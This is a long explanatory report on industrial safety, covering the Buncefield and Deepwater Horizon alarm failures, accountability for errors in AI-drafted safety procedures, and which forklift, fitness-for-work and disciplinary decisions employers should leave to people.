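TAV Engineering designed and made the independent switch, and Motherwell installed it in July 2004. The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. Lowering the lever was useful only on tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch.

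A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. TAV didn't explain this to Motherwell or the site, and Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was meant to stop tampering, so they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever was either left in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The people testing the switch were therefore liable to disable it while believing they had just shown it worked. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

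### How the courts divided the guilt

Five companies were convicted. SHP Online's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation* gives the fines, which came on top of £4.08 million in costs.

| Company | Role | Plea or verdict | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site day to day | Pleaded guilty | £3.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Legal operator of the site, owned by Total and Chevron | Guilty at trial of failing to prevent a major accident; admitted pollution | £1.45 million |
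| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring tank farm, which also leaked | Pleaded guilty | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | Guilty at trial | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and made the switch | Guilty at trial | £1,000 |

(The Competent Authority's appendix puts Total's fine at £2.6 million, but that figure doesn't fit the overall total of £5.35 million.)

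The convictions show that one company's guilt did not excuse another. The Competent Authority says Motherwell should have been able to rely on TAV to explain the padlock, but Motherwell's experienced staff should also have known better. The site operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, should have understood its own safety equipment, whoever supplied it. It had no employees, and its board met twice a year. It could choose how to carry out its role as operator but could not delegate its obligations. The House of Lords applied the same principle to a coal mine in 1937.

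The fines are a poor guide to how much each company was to blame. The switch's maker and installer together paid about 0.04% of the total, although the automatic shutdown failed largely because of them. SHP Online reports that TAV was dormant and Motherwell in liquidation, so the court probably set their fines by what they could pay. Guildhall Chambers' *Operation Chevron*, an account of a later refinery case, explains that British courts now follow a sentencing guideline that expressly takes into account an organisation's finances as well as the nature of the offence.

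Damages can be far larger than fines. Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences* puts Total's estimated liability for damages at up to £750 million, some 200 times its fine. A guilty supplier may have no money to pay compensation, so an employer shouldn't count on recovering its losses from the supplier.

Prosecutors charged TAV under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which sets out a business's general duty to people it doesn't employ, and not under section 6, which places a special duty on makers of work equipment. This suggests that a supplier can be guilty under the general duty even if its product isn't clearly covered by section 6.

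All five defendants were companies, not the supervisors who relied on the alarms. The official account describes at length the pressures on those supervisors. This is a better outcome than critics of human oversight might expect, although investigators took more than four years to establish what the other parties had done wrong.

### Alarms that someone has disabled

People deliberately disabled alarms on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, whereas the switch at Buncefield was disabled by accident. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling a well for BP. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

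Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon rig, told federal investigators that a fire and gas alarm had been "inhibited" for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew, according to PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says*. He said he had reported this to supervisors, who told him the orders were to leave it that way, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled [USA]* recounts. Williams was suing Transocean at the time, so his evidence warrants some caution.

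The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that some gas detectors were bypassed or not working. An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but didn't sound an alarm. However, the general alarm, which warns everyone on board, was never automatic. The crew's procedures required them to sound it after two gas detectors activated, but they failed to do so.

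The officer on watch knew about multiple gas alarms before the explosion. She could shut down the engines, which can ignite gas, but she had no training in when to do so and knew of no procedure that required it. The decision was also hard because the rig needed its engines to stay above the well. That may be a good reason to leave the decision to a person, but that person needs to know how to make it. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

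The crew had also bypassed a safeguard that needed no human response. It was supposed to cut power to the control panel for the blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency, if gas might get into the panel. The crew bypassed it because it also cut power at inconvenient times. A crew member told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same.

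The inquiries into the Deepwater Horizon disaster differed on how much the bypassed alarms mattered. The Coast Guard listed the bypassed alarms and shutdown systems among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit, and it criticised Transocean's safety management. The *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011), from the Maritime Administrator of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, the rig's flag state, concluded that the cause was a loss of control of the well, which it attributed to departures from engineering standards and approved plans and to a failure to react to several signs of trouble. Its summary doesn't list the bypassed alarms as a cause.

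The flag state had its own reputation to protect, since the Coast Guard's investigators had called its oversight ineffective. The head of the Coast Guard later rejected the investigators' conclusion that the flag state had failed to ensure the rig's compliance, according to Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon Joint* (2011). But the flag state's and the investigators' accounts are largely compatible. A working gas alarm could not have stopped the blowout, though it could have given people more time to get away. The uncertainty about cause does not excuse disabling an alarm, because an employer can breach its safety duty without causing an injury.

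Inhibiting a detector to let tired people sleep silences true alarms as well as false ones. The aim is reasonable, and a crew woken every night by false alarms will soon learn to ignore them. But Transocean could have repaired or moved the unreliable detectors, or made sure that every alarm still sounded for someone who was awake and had instructions to act on it.

Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), a US law firm's briefing for employers, describes a modern equivalent in which an employer disables alerts or makes a system less sensitive to reduce "noise". An injured worker's lawyers may call this willful blindness unless records from the time show that the employer had weighed the risks. This could affect careful employers as well. In the example warehouse, a less sensitive setting could lead drivers to answer more of the real alerts, even though the cameras would detect fewer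 dangers. The employer would have a sound reason for the change, but after an accident the change might look like an attempt to get rid of annoying alerts. The employer should therefore record the reason, who approved the change and what will protect people from the dangers the cameras miss.

### When the advice is wrong

A wrong recommendation can be harder to notice than a broken alarm because it looks like finished work. Suppose a manager asks an AI system for a procedure for clearing a jammed conveyor, and the draft is clear and well organised but leaves out locking off the power. If the manager signs it, a worker could lose a finger while following the employer's procedure exactly.

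According to Michigan Tech training slides dated August 2026, the most dangerous drafts are mostly correct but lack the specific controls that keep people alive, and overstretched reviewers give too much weight to good grammar and layout. The slides call this the "80/20 hazard trap", though the 80% is a figure of speech, not a measurement. Morgan Lewis gives more specific examples of what a draft may get wrong, such as a new state heat rule, or whether a job counts as construction or general industry under OSHA's rules.

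Many workplaces haven't settled who answers for such mistakes. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US company that sells safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content, according to *Human Resources Director*. Some of the others may work under a policy they don't know about, but it wouldn't help them much.

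People also disagreed about whether anyone checks the drafts. Among company leaders, 74% said the drafts were independently reviewed, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Frontline workers may not see the reviews, since only 31% of them said they could see how safety documents are produced. That explanation is less likely for safety professionals, who would normally do the reviewing. Their answers suggest that some leaders think drafts are being checked when they aren't, though the article doesn't give the number of people in each group.

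Thirty-six percent of respondents said they had come across AI-written safety documents that were out of date, too vague or missing a step. One in five reported a bad outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss, and 3% reported a serious injury. These causal links are the respondents' own judgments, and nobody appears to have investigated the incidents.

The survey also included a small experiment. Each respondent read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake, and the researchers randomly varied who had written the procedure.

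| Who wrote the procedure | Share blaming company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
| A person | 49% |
| AI, followed by a review | 39% |

Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document when an unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 170 people. With groups that size, the gap of 17 percentage points between reviewed and unreviewed drafts is unlikely to be chance, but the 7-point gap between a person's work and an unreviewed AI draft could easily be. People seem to care more about whether somebody checked the procedure than about who wrote it.

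The survey measures opinion, not law. Workers may blame their leaders less if a reviewer checked the procedure but missed the locking-off step, but the employer still has an unsafe procedure. A court would want to know whether the reviewer was competent, had enough time and compared the draft with the actual conveyor. TRADESAFE also sells lockout devices, which are used to lock off a machine's power, so it benefits from attention to mistakes in safety procedures. Its vice president recommends that a named person sign each procedure and answer for it, which is still sensible advice.

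In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, according to EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*. The company had used AI to create specifications, procedures and production records for drugs without checking that they were accurate and met the rules. The FDA treated the failure to review them as the company's own, and a safety regulator probably would too. However, the letter concerned drug quality, not worker safety, and a warning letter isn't a court ruling.

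### Whether a silent system can excuse the employer

Morgan Lewis argues that if a system fails to flag a hazard, the employer "cannot credibly argue" that the lack of an alert absolved it of responsibility. In its example, software may not recognise the hazard of a crane working in a warehouse because the situation is unusual, but a supervisor can. The firm makes a similar point about risk scores. A model may give a job a low score because nobody has been hurt doing it, even though the weather has changed or the crew is new.

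Another American law firm had earlier treated the question as open. Fisher Phillips' *Artificial Intelligence for the Safety Professional* (2025) asks whether the developer, the employer or the safety professionals are responsible when an AI system overlooks a hazard, "or all of the above?" It advises employers to negotiate indemnity clauses with suppliers and to watch for clauses that limit what a supplier has to pay. The two firms mostly answer different questions, since Morgan Lewis discusses what the employer owes its workers, while an indemnity determines which company ultimately pays.

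Both firms advise employers, and Morgan Lewis argues from the statute and general principles without citing a judgment on an AI safety tool that failed. Its conclusion, though limited, is sound, because an employer that says only "the camera didn't warn us" has described the failure of one precaution without addressing the others.

An employer isn't necessarily at fault when a system gives no warning. Suppose the warehouse has put up barriers wherever it can and uses cameras only at a crossing that has to stay open. It tested the cameras at night and in the rain before relying on them. It keeps the lenses clean, limits the forklifts' speed and sends a dummy through the crossing every week. One evening a hidden software fault freezes a camera while its status light stays green, and a forklift hits someone an hour later.

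This employer may well have done everything reasonably practicable. It would have to prove this in Britain but not in Australia, and in the United States the government would have trouble showing that the employer knew or should have known about the fault. The injured worker might still have a product liability claim against the supplier. In each country the employer's defence would depend on the barriers, the tests and the speed limit, and the lack of a warning from the camera would not strengthen it.

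The defence is much weaker for failures that the employer should expect. The warehouse's cameras miss about one dangerous encounter every two shifts, so an ordinary miss is foreseeable. The employer needs some other protection for those encounters, or a good reason why none was practicable.

Whether an employer can reasonably discover a fault also depends on the fault's size. If the employer tests a camera by sending a dummy past it 20 times, a dead camera will miss the dummy every time. But if an update has cut the detection rate from 95% to 90%, the expected number of misses rises only from one to two, which nobody could distinguish from chance. It is fair to blame the employer for not noticing the dead camera, but the employer depends on the supplier to report the smaller decline.

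Buncefield shows that an employer's records of validating, maintaining and checking a system may be poor evidence that the system works. The site had a new switch, a specialist contractor, periodic tests and independent audits. But the tests could leave the switch disabled, and the auditors looked at whether procedures existed without checking whether anyone followed them. A contractor wrote the site's safety report, and the board never scrutinised it.

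The case doesn't establish how much checking the ordinary standard requires. Hertfordshire Oil Storage was convicted under special rules for major hazard sites, which require "all measures necessary" to prevent a major accident, and Total pleaded guilty, so the court didn't have to decide what would have been enough. Both companies would also have had a stronger case if the gauge had not already stuck 14 times in little more than three months, which gave them reason to expect another failure.

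## Which safety decisions should stay with a person

A driver who hears a buzzer two seconds before a collision and a manager who has a week to check an AI-drafted procedure are both "humans in the loop". The manager can make use of that position, but the driver mostly can't. A general call for human involvement therefore doesn't help an employer decide what to automate. It is more useful to ask four questions about each decision:

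- Is there time for a person to act?
- Can someone undo the step if it turns out to be wrong?
- Does the decision need facts that the sensors lack?
- Does it weigh one person's risk against another person's benefit?

If there is time to act, a person should normally take any step that is hard to undo, depends on local knowledge or puts one person at risk for another's benefit. If there isn't, the employer has to automate the step, even if a person would decide better, or arrange the work so that the step isn't needed. The people who make those arrangements should consider the same three factors.

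The question about risk and benefit is the least technical, because no measurement can determine how much danger a pedestrian should face so that a lorry leaves on time. Any setting in the software reflects somebody's answer, and the pedestrian can reasonably expect that person to justify it.

### Two seconds in the aisle

Suppose a forklift in the example warehouse is travelling at 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h, when the system detects a pedestrian 6 metres ahead. The truck brakes at 3 m/s². If braking starts after a delay of *t* seconds, the distance it needs in metres is

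3*t* + 3² / (2 × 3) = 3*t* + 1.5

A driver who reacts in one second needs 4.5 metres to stop and avoids the pedestrian. A driver who takes two seconds needs 7.5 metres, and the truck reaches the pedestrian just as it begins to brake. An automatic stop with an assumed delay of 0.2 seconds needs only 2.1 metres. A supervisor watching a dashboard could not prevent the collision, because they would have to read the message and radio the driver, who would still have to react.

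Real forklifts may need more distance to stop than the one in the example. *Forklift safety* (2018), a guide from NT WorkSafe, the regulator in Australia's Northern Territory, gives 1.5 seconds as a typical reaction time. It gives a total stopping distance of 7 to 8 metres for a 2.5-tonne forklift travelling at 12 km/h, with an alert driver on a dry, even floor. Those figures imply braking at roughly 1.9 to 2.8 m/s². The table shows the distance needed to stop from 3 m/s with the example's brakes and with the weakest braking in that range.

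| Who or what brakes | Delay | Distance at 3 m/s² | Distance at 1.9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.2 s | 2.1 m | 3.0 m |
| Quick driver | 1 s | 4.5 m | 5.4 m |
| Typical driver | 1.5 s | 6.0 m | 6.9 m |
| Slow driver | 2 s | 7.5 m | 8.4 m |

Even with the better brakes, the typical driver stops with no distance to spare. So the machine should stop the truck.

People still decide how fast forklifts may travel. WorkSafe Victoria's *Forklift hazards and risk controls* recommends limiting them to walking pace, 5 to 7 km/h, where pedestrians may be present. At 6 km/h, even a driver who reacts slowly and has weaker brakes would stop in about 4 metres. A manager who lowers the speed limit therefore gives drivers more time to react.

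If racking hides a pedestrian until a truck travelling at 3 m/s is 2 metres away, even the automatic stop comes slightly too late. Somebody has to move the racking, put up a barrier or slow the trucks down. People should decide the layout, the speed limit and when a stopped truck starts again.

### Accepting risks and choosing settings

The cameras in the example miss one dangerous encounter every two shifts, or 250 a year with two shifts a day and 250 working days. Software can calculate this number, but a manager with the authority to buy a footbridge should decide whether to buy it or accept the residual risk, because the pedestrians face the danger while the business benefits from the open aisle.

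The EU's Framework Directive (*Council Directive of 12 June 1989*, 1989) supports the same conclusion. Article 9 requires employers to decide on protective measures, and Article 11 requires them to consult workers or their representatives in advance about any measure that may substantially affect safety. Consultation need not reduce output much. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved productivity gains while improving job quality.

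Setting an alert threshold involves the same trade-off. Software can help by replaying old footage at hundreds of settings and counting the misses and false alarms at each. A person should then consult the drivers and pedestrians and choose the setting. The system could safely make itself more sensitive in some conditions, such as at night, if people have approved the range. It shouldn't make itself less sensitive just because drivers keep dismissing its alerts, since they may be dismissing real ones out of habit.

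For the same reasons, a person must approve turning an alert off completely, even for an hour. That person should know what the alert protects against and what will replace it in the meantime, so a technician who knows only that the noise is annoying shouldn't make the decision.

Approving a procedure is rarely urgent, and an employer can easily withdraw a bad one before anyone gets hurt following it. The main reason to involve a person is that the draft may not match the job. Someone who has seen the conveyor, preferably with a worker who clears it, can tell whether the isolation switch is where the draft shows it. The reviewer also needs time to check. Article 7 of the directive requires employers to give the workers they designate for safety tasks "adequate time", so a designated safety adviser has grounds to complain if given too many drafts to check properly.

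Software can still provide a second check on procedures. For example, it could block a procedure that leaves out locking off the power, without having the authority to approve procedures.

### Restarting a truck and overriding an alert

A person should restart the truck after a stop, because restarting is usually riskier than stopping. An unnecessary stop may waste ten seconds, but a restart can crush someone who has crouched behind the load. There is nearly always time to look before restarting, and the driver can see things that the camera can't, such as a pallet that has shifted.

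That person doesn't always have to be a supervisor. If the system stopped a truck at each of its 209 alerts per shift and every restart required a two-minute wait for approval, the trucks would lose a total of about seven hours per shift. Drivers would soon look for ways to bypass the system. A better rule would let the driver look around and restart after an ordinary stop, and require a supervisor if the truck has touched someone, dropped its load or stopped repeatedly at the same place.

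One reasonable exception is a slow driverless trolley that can sense its whole path. It could restart by itself when the path clears, because a person may have nothing relevant to add.

The same reasoning applies to overriding an alert. A driver may suspect that the system has mistaken a reflection in plastic wrap for a person, but need a moment to be sure. The truck should slow or stop before the driver can dismiss the alert. Nobody should be able to cancel a protective stop while the truck is still moving towards the place where the system detected someone.

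Anyone should be free to stop a truck even when the system has given no alert, because somebody can restart it if they are wrong.

### Fitness for work and discipline

Judging fitness for work involves an urgent decision and a slower one. If a camera detects that a truck driver's eyes have closed, it has to sound the alarm immediately. Whether the driver should finish the trip depends on facts the camera can't detect, such as a new medicine, a sick child at home or a second job. The Framework Directive requires employers to consider workers' capabilities when assigning tasks, and the camera measures only a small part of those capabilities.

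A system could reasonably stop a driver from starting a vehicle for an hour, because a manager can correct a mistake and pay the driver for the lost time. A longer ban can take away someone's livelihood, so a person should decide whether to impose it, with medical advice if health is in question. If the system rates a driver as fit but the driver says they are too tired, the manager should listen to the driver.

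Discipline is the clearest example of a decision that should stay with a person. It is rarely urgent, and an apology doesn't fully make up for a wrongful dismissal. An alert log can't show whether a driver's targets left time to stop. Managers may also benefit from blaming a driver for a problem the managers caused, so the person deciding shouldn't be the one who set the targets or chose the alert settings.

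EU platform rules already require a person to decide on suspensions and dismissals. The *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*, a treaty from the UN's International Labour Organization, is less strict. It requires platforms to offer a review, with "appropriate human involvement", of decisions such as deactivating an account.

Conventional employees often have less protection than platform workers. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's labour-law blog, notes that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation focuses on decisions based solely on automated processing. It may therefore not apply when a person took part, even if the software's recommendation strongly influenced the result. The article argues that anyone whose livelihood is at stake should get an explanation and a genuine human review, whether or not they work through a platform.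 This argument is persuasive for disciplinary decisions about safety, since a forklift driver can lose a job over an alert log as easily as a courier can lose a platform account.

### The right to leave danger

Workers can leave serious and imminent danger without waiting for a system to confirm it. Article 13 of the ILO's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention, 1981* (Convention 155) protects workers from "undue consequences" for leaving a situation they have "reasonable justification to believe" could soon kill them or seriously harm their health.

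The test is whether the worker had good reason for the belief. Suppose someone cleaning a tank smells solvent and feels dizzy, but the gas detector shows a normal reading. The smell and dizziness are evidence of danger, so the reading can't remove the right by itself. The detector may measure a different gas, sit too far away or be broken. But its reading is also evidence, and the worker's belief might be unreasonable if a technician had just checked the same spot with a second instrument and explained the smell.

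Article 8 of the Framework Directive protects workers who leave in the event of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" but, unlike the convention, doesn't mention what they believe. A worker who makes a reasonable mistake about the danger might therefore have weaker protection under the directive's wording than under the convention's, depending on national law. Even so, the right to leave depends on the danger, so a worker still has that right when a detector fails to register the danger.

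Article 8 also covers danger to other people. Workers who can't reach their immediate superior must be able to take appropriate steps using their knowledge and the technical means they have. The employer may not penalise them for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. For example, a picker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor and can't reach the supervisor can press the emergency stop, even if the control screen shows nothing wrong.

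Under Article 19 of the convention, an employer can't require workers to return while an imminent and serious danger continues. The directive tells employers not to ask workers to resume work in such conditions, except in exceptional cases and for properly substantiated reasons. In the tank example, a manager who wants the cleaner to return should find out where the smell comes from rather than just citing the detector, which the cleaner already doubts.

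Convention 155 binds only the countries that have ratified it, but the ILO has counted a safe and healthy workplace among the fundamental rights at work since 2022, as a handbook for workers from Malaysia's workplace safety department notes (DOSH, 2026). The ILO's 2026 platform convention extends the right to leave a dangerous situation to platform workers, whatever their employment status, though they must tell the platform without delay. The convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and only in countries that ratify it.

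Software can undermine this right without any manager intending it. If a courier abandons a delivery because a road is flooding, an app may record a late order and offer the courier less work the next day. That looks like an undue consequence. Employers and platforms that score performance automatically need a way to exclude such cases from the scores.

### When a machine decides better

The argument so far may give people too much credit. *Nobody's Perfect* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) argues that modern industrial sites overload forklift operators' attention and that AI vision can distinguish real pedestrian hazards from background noise. The objection applies to more than braking. A camera can detect that a driver's eyes have closed when no supervisor is there, and software can check 80 procedures against the rules without the lapses that boredom causes in people. If the machine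 makes better decisions, an employer's insistence on human approval may get people hurt.

Adding a person may not help either. In the pooled experiments on people working with AI, people tended to make the result worse when the AI was the better of the two. The question about missing facts is also easy to abuse, because people often think they know something the system doesn't. An employer can at least ask them to name it. "Somebody moved the racking on Tuesday" is a reason to overrule the software, but "I have a feeling about this one" usually isn't. (The right to leave danger is more generous, and should be, because the worker who stays may die.)

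The objection is correct for many decisions that depend mainly on time or information. Sensors and software are improving quickly, and a second camera behind the truck may remove the main reason for having the driver check before a restart. Employers should therefore expect some of the answers above to change.

The case for automation is much weaker for decisions that trade one person's risk for another's benefit. With better predictions, the manager would know more precisely how many pedestrians the open aisle is likely to injure, but would still have to judge whether faster loading is worth those injuries. A critic could reply that a manager with a bonus for fast loading will judge this badly, and that an impartial program might be fairer. That is a good reason to publish the program's estimate and involve the pedestrians, but not to remove the manager, who can be made to explain the choice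 and can lose the bonus.

### When automatic stops cause harm

An automatic stop can injure someone. WorkSafe Queensland's *Workers struck by forklifts in separate incidents* warns that a loaded forklift can't brake at full power without the load sliding or falling off the forks or the truck tipping forwards. If a stop designed for an empty truck activates on one carrying a tall pallet, the load could fall on the pedestrian the stop was meant to protect. CCOHS's *Forklift Trucks*, guidance from Canada's national centre for workplace safety, advises setting speed limits and exclusion zones that allow for the braking distance of loaded trucks and the distance that loads could fall.

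A truck can brake more gently if it starts braking sooner. With a 0.2-second delay, the truck in the example could brake at only 1 m/s², a third of the original rate, and still stop in 5.1 metres. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes that gently would need 7.5 metres and hit the pedestrian. So an automatic system could slow the truck gently at first and brake harder only if the person is very close. This works only if the system detects people early enough, which again depends on the layout.

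False alarms are a harder problem. With about 200 per shift, a system that stopped the truck at every alert would annoy everybody and put many loads at risk for no reason. People would probably bypass it, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon bypassed a shutdown that kept cutting power at inconvenient times. The directive forbids workers to disconnect safety devices "arbitrarily", but they won't leave an unusable device on for long. The employer could use a stricter threshold for stopping than for slowing down, and should treat a bypass as a sign that the design is flawed.

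Adding an automatic stop to an existing truck can also introduce new hazards, so WorkSafe Victoria advises consulting the manufacturer or supplier where possible. The regulator says that safety features such as automatic braking don't remove the operator's responsibility for safety. But a driver whose truck usually stops by itself may watch the aisle less closely, so the speed limit and the barriers have to stay after automatic braking is added.

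These problems are reasons to design automatic stops carefully and test them with loads. They don't give a driver with two seconds enough time.

### What evidence would justify handing over a decision

To decide whether a person should keep a safety decision, an employer needs to know how the person alone, the system alone and the two together perform on the same cases, because any of the three could be best. A supplier's accuracy figure isn't enough. The comparison should take place at the employer's own site, including in dark areas and wet weather, and should count missed hazards and false alarms separately. Someone other than the supplier should judge the results.

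The employer also needs enough cases to judge the miss rate. If a system misses none of 300 dangerous encounters, the employer can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 1%, assuming the encounters are typical and independent. The example warehouse has 10 dangerous encounters a shift, so collecting 300 would take 30 shifts. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 300 shifts. If only one encounter in 20 happens on a wet night, collecting 300 of those would take 600 shifts, so it would be quicker to stage them with a dummy.

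The amount of evidence an employer needs depends on the harm a mistake could cause. Before letting a system slow a truck, the employer mainly needs to know that the system detects more dangers than drivers do and that the slowing doesn't spill loads. Before letting it restart the truck, the employer needs much stronger evidence that the system doesn't miss people, including those who are kneeling or partly hidden. The employer also needs to know what happens when a sensor fails, because if a blocked camera makes an occupied aisle appear empty, the system could start the truck with someone in its path.

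To test a system that rates drivers' fitness for work, the employer would have to compare its ratings with a separate measure, such as performance in a driving simulator, and find out how well supervisors judge the same drivers. Supervisors may be poor at this, so even a mediocre system could be a better first check. It would still need to work about equally well for drivers with different faces, glasses and medical conditions, because a system that is accurate on average could repeatedly send home a group of drivers who are fit to work.

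## How an employer can keep control of a system it relies on

A system that does well in a comparison like this can do worse six months later, after a software update, a change of layout or a build-up of winter dirt on the lenses. An employer that relies on the system therefore has to keep checking it and give the people who check it enough time.

*Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) offers a framework that covers an AI system from planning to retirement. *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), a summary from the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research organisation where Bierbrier and Jetha developed the framework, lists seven stages: purpose, data, training, testing, deployment, monitoring and retirement. The researchers drew the framework from existing literature and call it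 preliminary, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. An employer buying a finished camera system has little influence over the data and training, except through the contract.

### Before buying

The employer should start with the hazard. In the NIOSH-funded article *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) imagines a factory where a vision system shuts off dangerous machinery when someone enters a restricted area, and asks whether a laser curtain or a door with a switch might be safer. A technician can test either one in a minute, and neither needs training data. In the example warehouse, the employer would first look at barriers, one-way aisles and separate hours for forklifts, and then consider cameras for any remaining crossings.

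Employers should involve workers before ordering a system, because workers know which corners flood and where people take shortcuts. They may also be the only people to ask about the system's weaknesses. A 2022 review for EU-OSHA examined 55 manuals, codes of practice and other materials on monitoring systems, and found that those from manufacturers and companies using the systems left out the systems' limitations. The reviewers thought firms might cover these in talks instead, since many of the materials were short videos or posters. The companies they interviewed said they tested new systems with their workers before introducing them.

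Reviewing ordinary footage is a slow way to find missed hazards during the site test. In the warehouse, the cameras give no alert in about 9,790 encounters a shift. On average, one of these every two shifts is a missed hazard. Someone watching random clips of these encounters would have to watch nearly 20,000 to find one miss, which would take about 54 hours at ten seconds a clip.

Tests with a dummy are much quicker. The tester should try the dummy standing, crouching, in a dark coat and half hidden behind a pallet, and record the results for each condition separately. A system that detects the dummy in 19 out of 20 tests may still be bad at detecting crouching workers if the one it missed was the only test with the dummy crouching.

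### What to put in the contract

Sadowski and Howard (2025), in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, distinguish controls that an employer can put in place by redesigning the work from those that only the software's developer can provide. The contract is where the employer gets the second kind. For the warehouse cameras, it should include:

- access to the logs and footage, including footage from times when the system gave no alert
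- notice of every update, with the results of running the new version on old footage, and the right to keep the old version until the site has repeated its own tests
- the system's limits in writing, covering light, weather, distance, speed, clothing and posture.

The third item matters because a system can work well in one place and badly in another. Sadowski gives the example of a ventilation system trained in dry California that malfunctions in humid Florida.

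Sadowski thinks suppliers respond to what buyers ask for. But a CDC summary of advice from NIOSH, which is part of the CDC, says it would be "technically burdensome" for employers to acquire the skills to verify an AI system independently. It suggests joint evaluations with the developer, independent audits, certification, or a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It also warns that faults can stay hidden until a system is in use, so a certificate can't replace the test with the dummy.

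### A response for every alert

Once the system is running, each kind of alert needs somebody to deal with it. HSE's basic rule for control rooms, given in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, is that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. The table shows how the warehouse might apply this. The times are illustrative, and each shift's roster would name a person and a deputy for each role.

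| Alert | Who responds | How soon | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to a moving truck | The truck slows automatically; the driver stops and looks | At once | The truck stops |
| Reviewer confirms a dangerous encounter | Shift supervisor talks to those involved and checks the spot | Before the shift ends | Site manager gets a message |
| Three confirmed dangers at one corner in a week | Safety adviser proposes a physical change | Two working days | Site manager closes the corner to trucks |
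| Camera blocked, misaligned or offline | Shift supervisor posts a spotter | Ten minutes | Trucks stop using the crossing |

The fourth row covers the kind of message that Centurion left in its daily reports for eight weeks. This kind of message deserves a faster response than most ordinary alerts.

The supervisor and the spotter need authority to stop the trucks without asking anyone, and the manager shouldn't count the lost minutes against them. People who override an alert should record why, ideally by choosing from a short list with room for a comment. If drivers choose "reflection" 30 times for alerts from the same camera, someone needs to move the camera or cover the shiny surface.

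HSE's *Control systems* gives a planning figure for how often operators fail to take the right action, which is about one time in ten even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may improve this to one in 100 at best. At the one-in-ten rate, the warehouse's drivers would deal with about 8.5 of the 9.5 real alerts each shift. Including the dangers that the cameras miss, about 1.5 dangerous encounters a shift would get no proper response. The drivers will probably do worse, because they have only two seconds to react and the buzzer is usually wrong.

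### How much time the review takes

Suppose the employer wants someone to review every alert, and each review takes three minutes. The reviewer watches the clip, checks what else was happening in the aisle, decides whether the danger was real and records the decision. If an eight-hour shift produces 209 alerts, reviewing them takes about 10.5 hours, so one reviewer can't finish within a shift even without a break.

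The table compares this with two alternatives. The last column assumes two shifts a day, 250 days a year, and about 1,700 working hours a year for each full-time reviewer.

| Arrangement | Alerts per shift | Review time per shift | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false-alarm rate, three minutes for each alert | 209 | 10.5 hours | About 3 |
| 2% false-alarm rate, 30 seconds to sort each alert, then 15 minutes on each real one | 209 | 4.1 hours | A little over 1 |
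| 0.2% false-alarm rate, three minutes for each alert | 30 | 1.5 hours | Less than half of one |

Reducing false alarms saves far more time than hurrying the reviewer, although the last row assumes that the cameras still detect 95% of dangers.

Now suppose the manager skips this calculation and adds "reviews camera alerts" to the duties of a shift supervisor who can spare an hour. At three minutes each, the supervisor gets through 20 alerts, of which about one is real. The other 189 stay unread, including eight or nine real ones. Because the supervisor started at the top of the list, the order in which the software displayed the alerts determined which ones the supervisor checked, although nobody had decided that the rest were unimportant.

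When a supervisor has more alerts than they have time to review, the software makes the decisions in practice, even though the supervisor is officially in charge and has to answer for them. The supervisor might also clear the backlog by marking every alert as reviewed, which would make the monthly figures look good even if many alerts had not been checked. Before naming a reviewer, a manager should multiply the number of alerts by the minutes each one takes and compare the result with the hours that person has available.

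### Alarm standards from control rooms

Process plants had this problem decades ago. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day, or two or three every ten minutes. The example warehouse produces more than four in the same period.

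Two documents have shaped how such plants now manage alarms. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that the International Society of Automation first published in 2009 and updated in 2016. It led to an international standard, IEC 62682. According to *Alarm Management* (2021), slides from the engineering company ABB, EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements, so a plant can't claim to comply with it, whereas IEC 62682 does set requirements.

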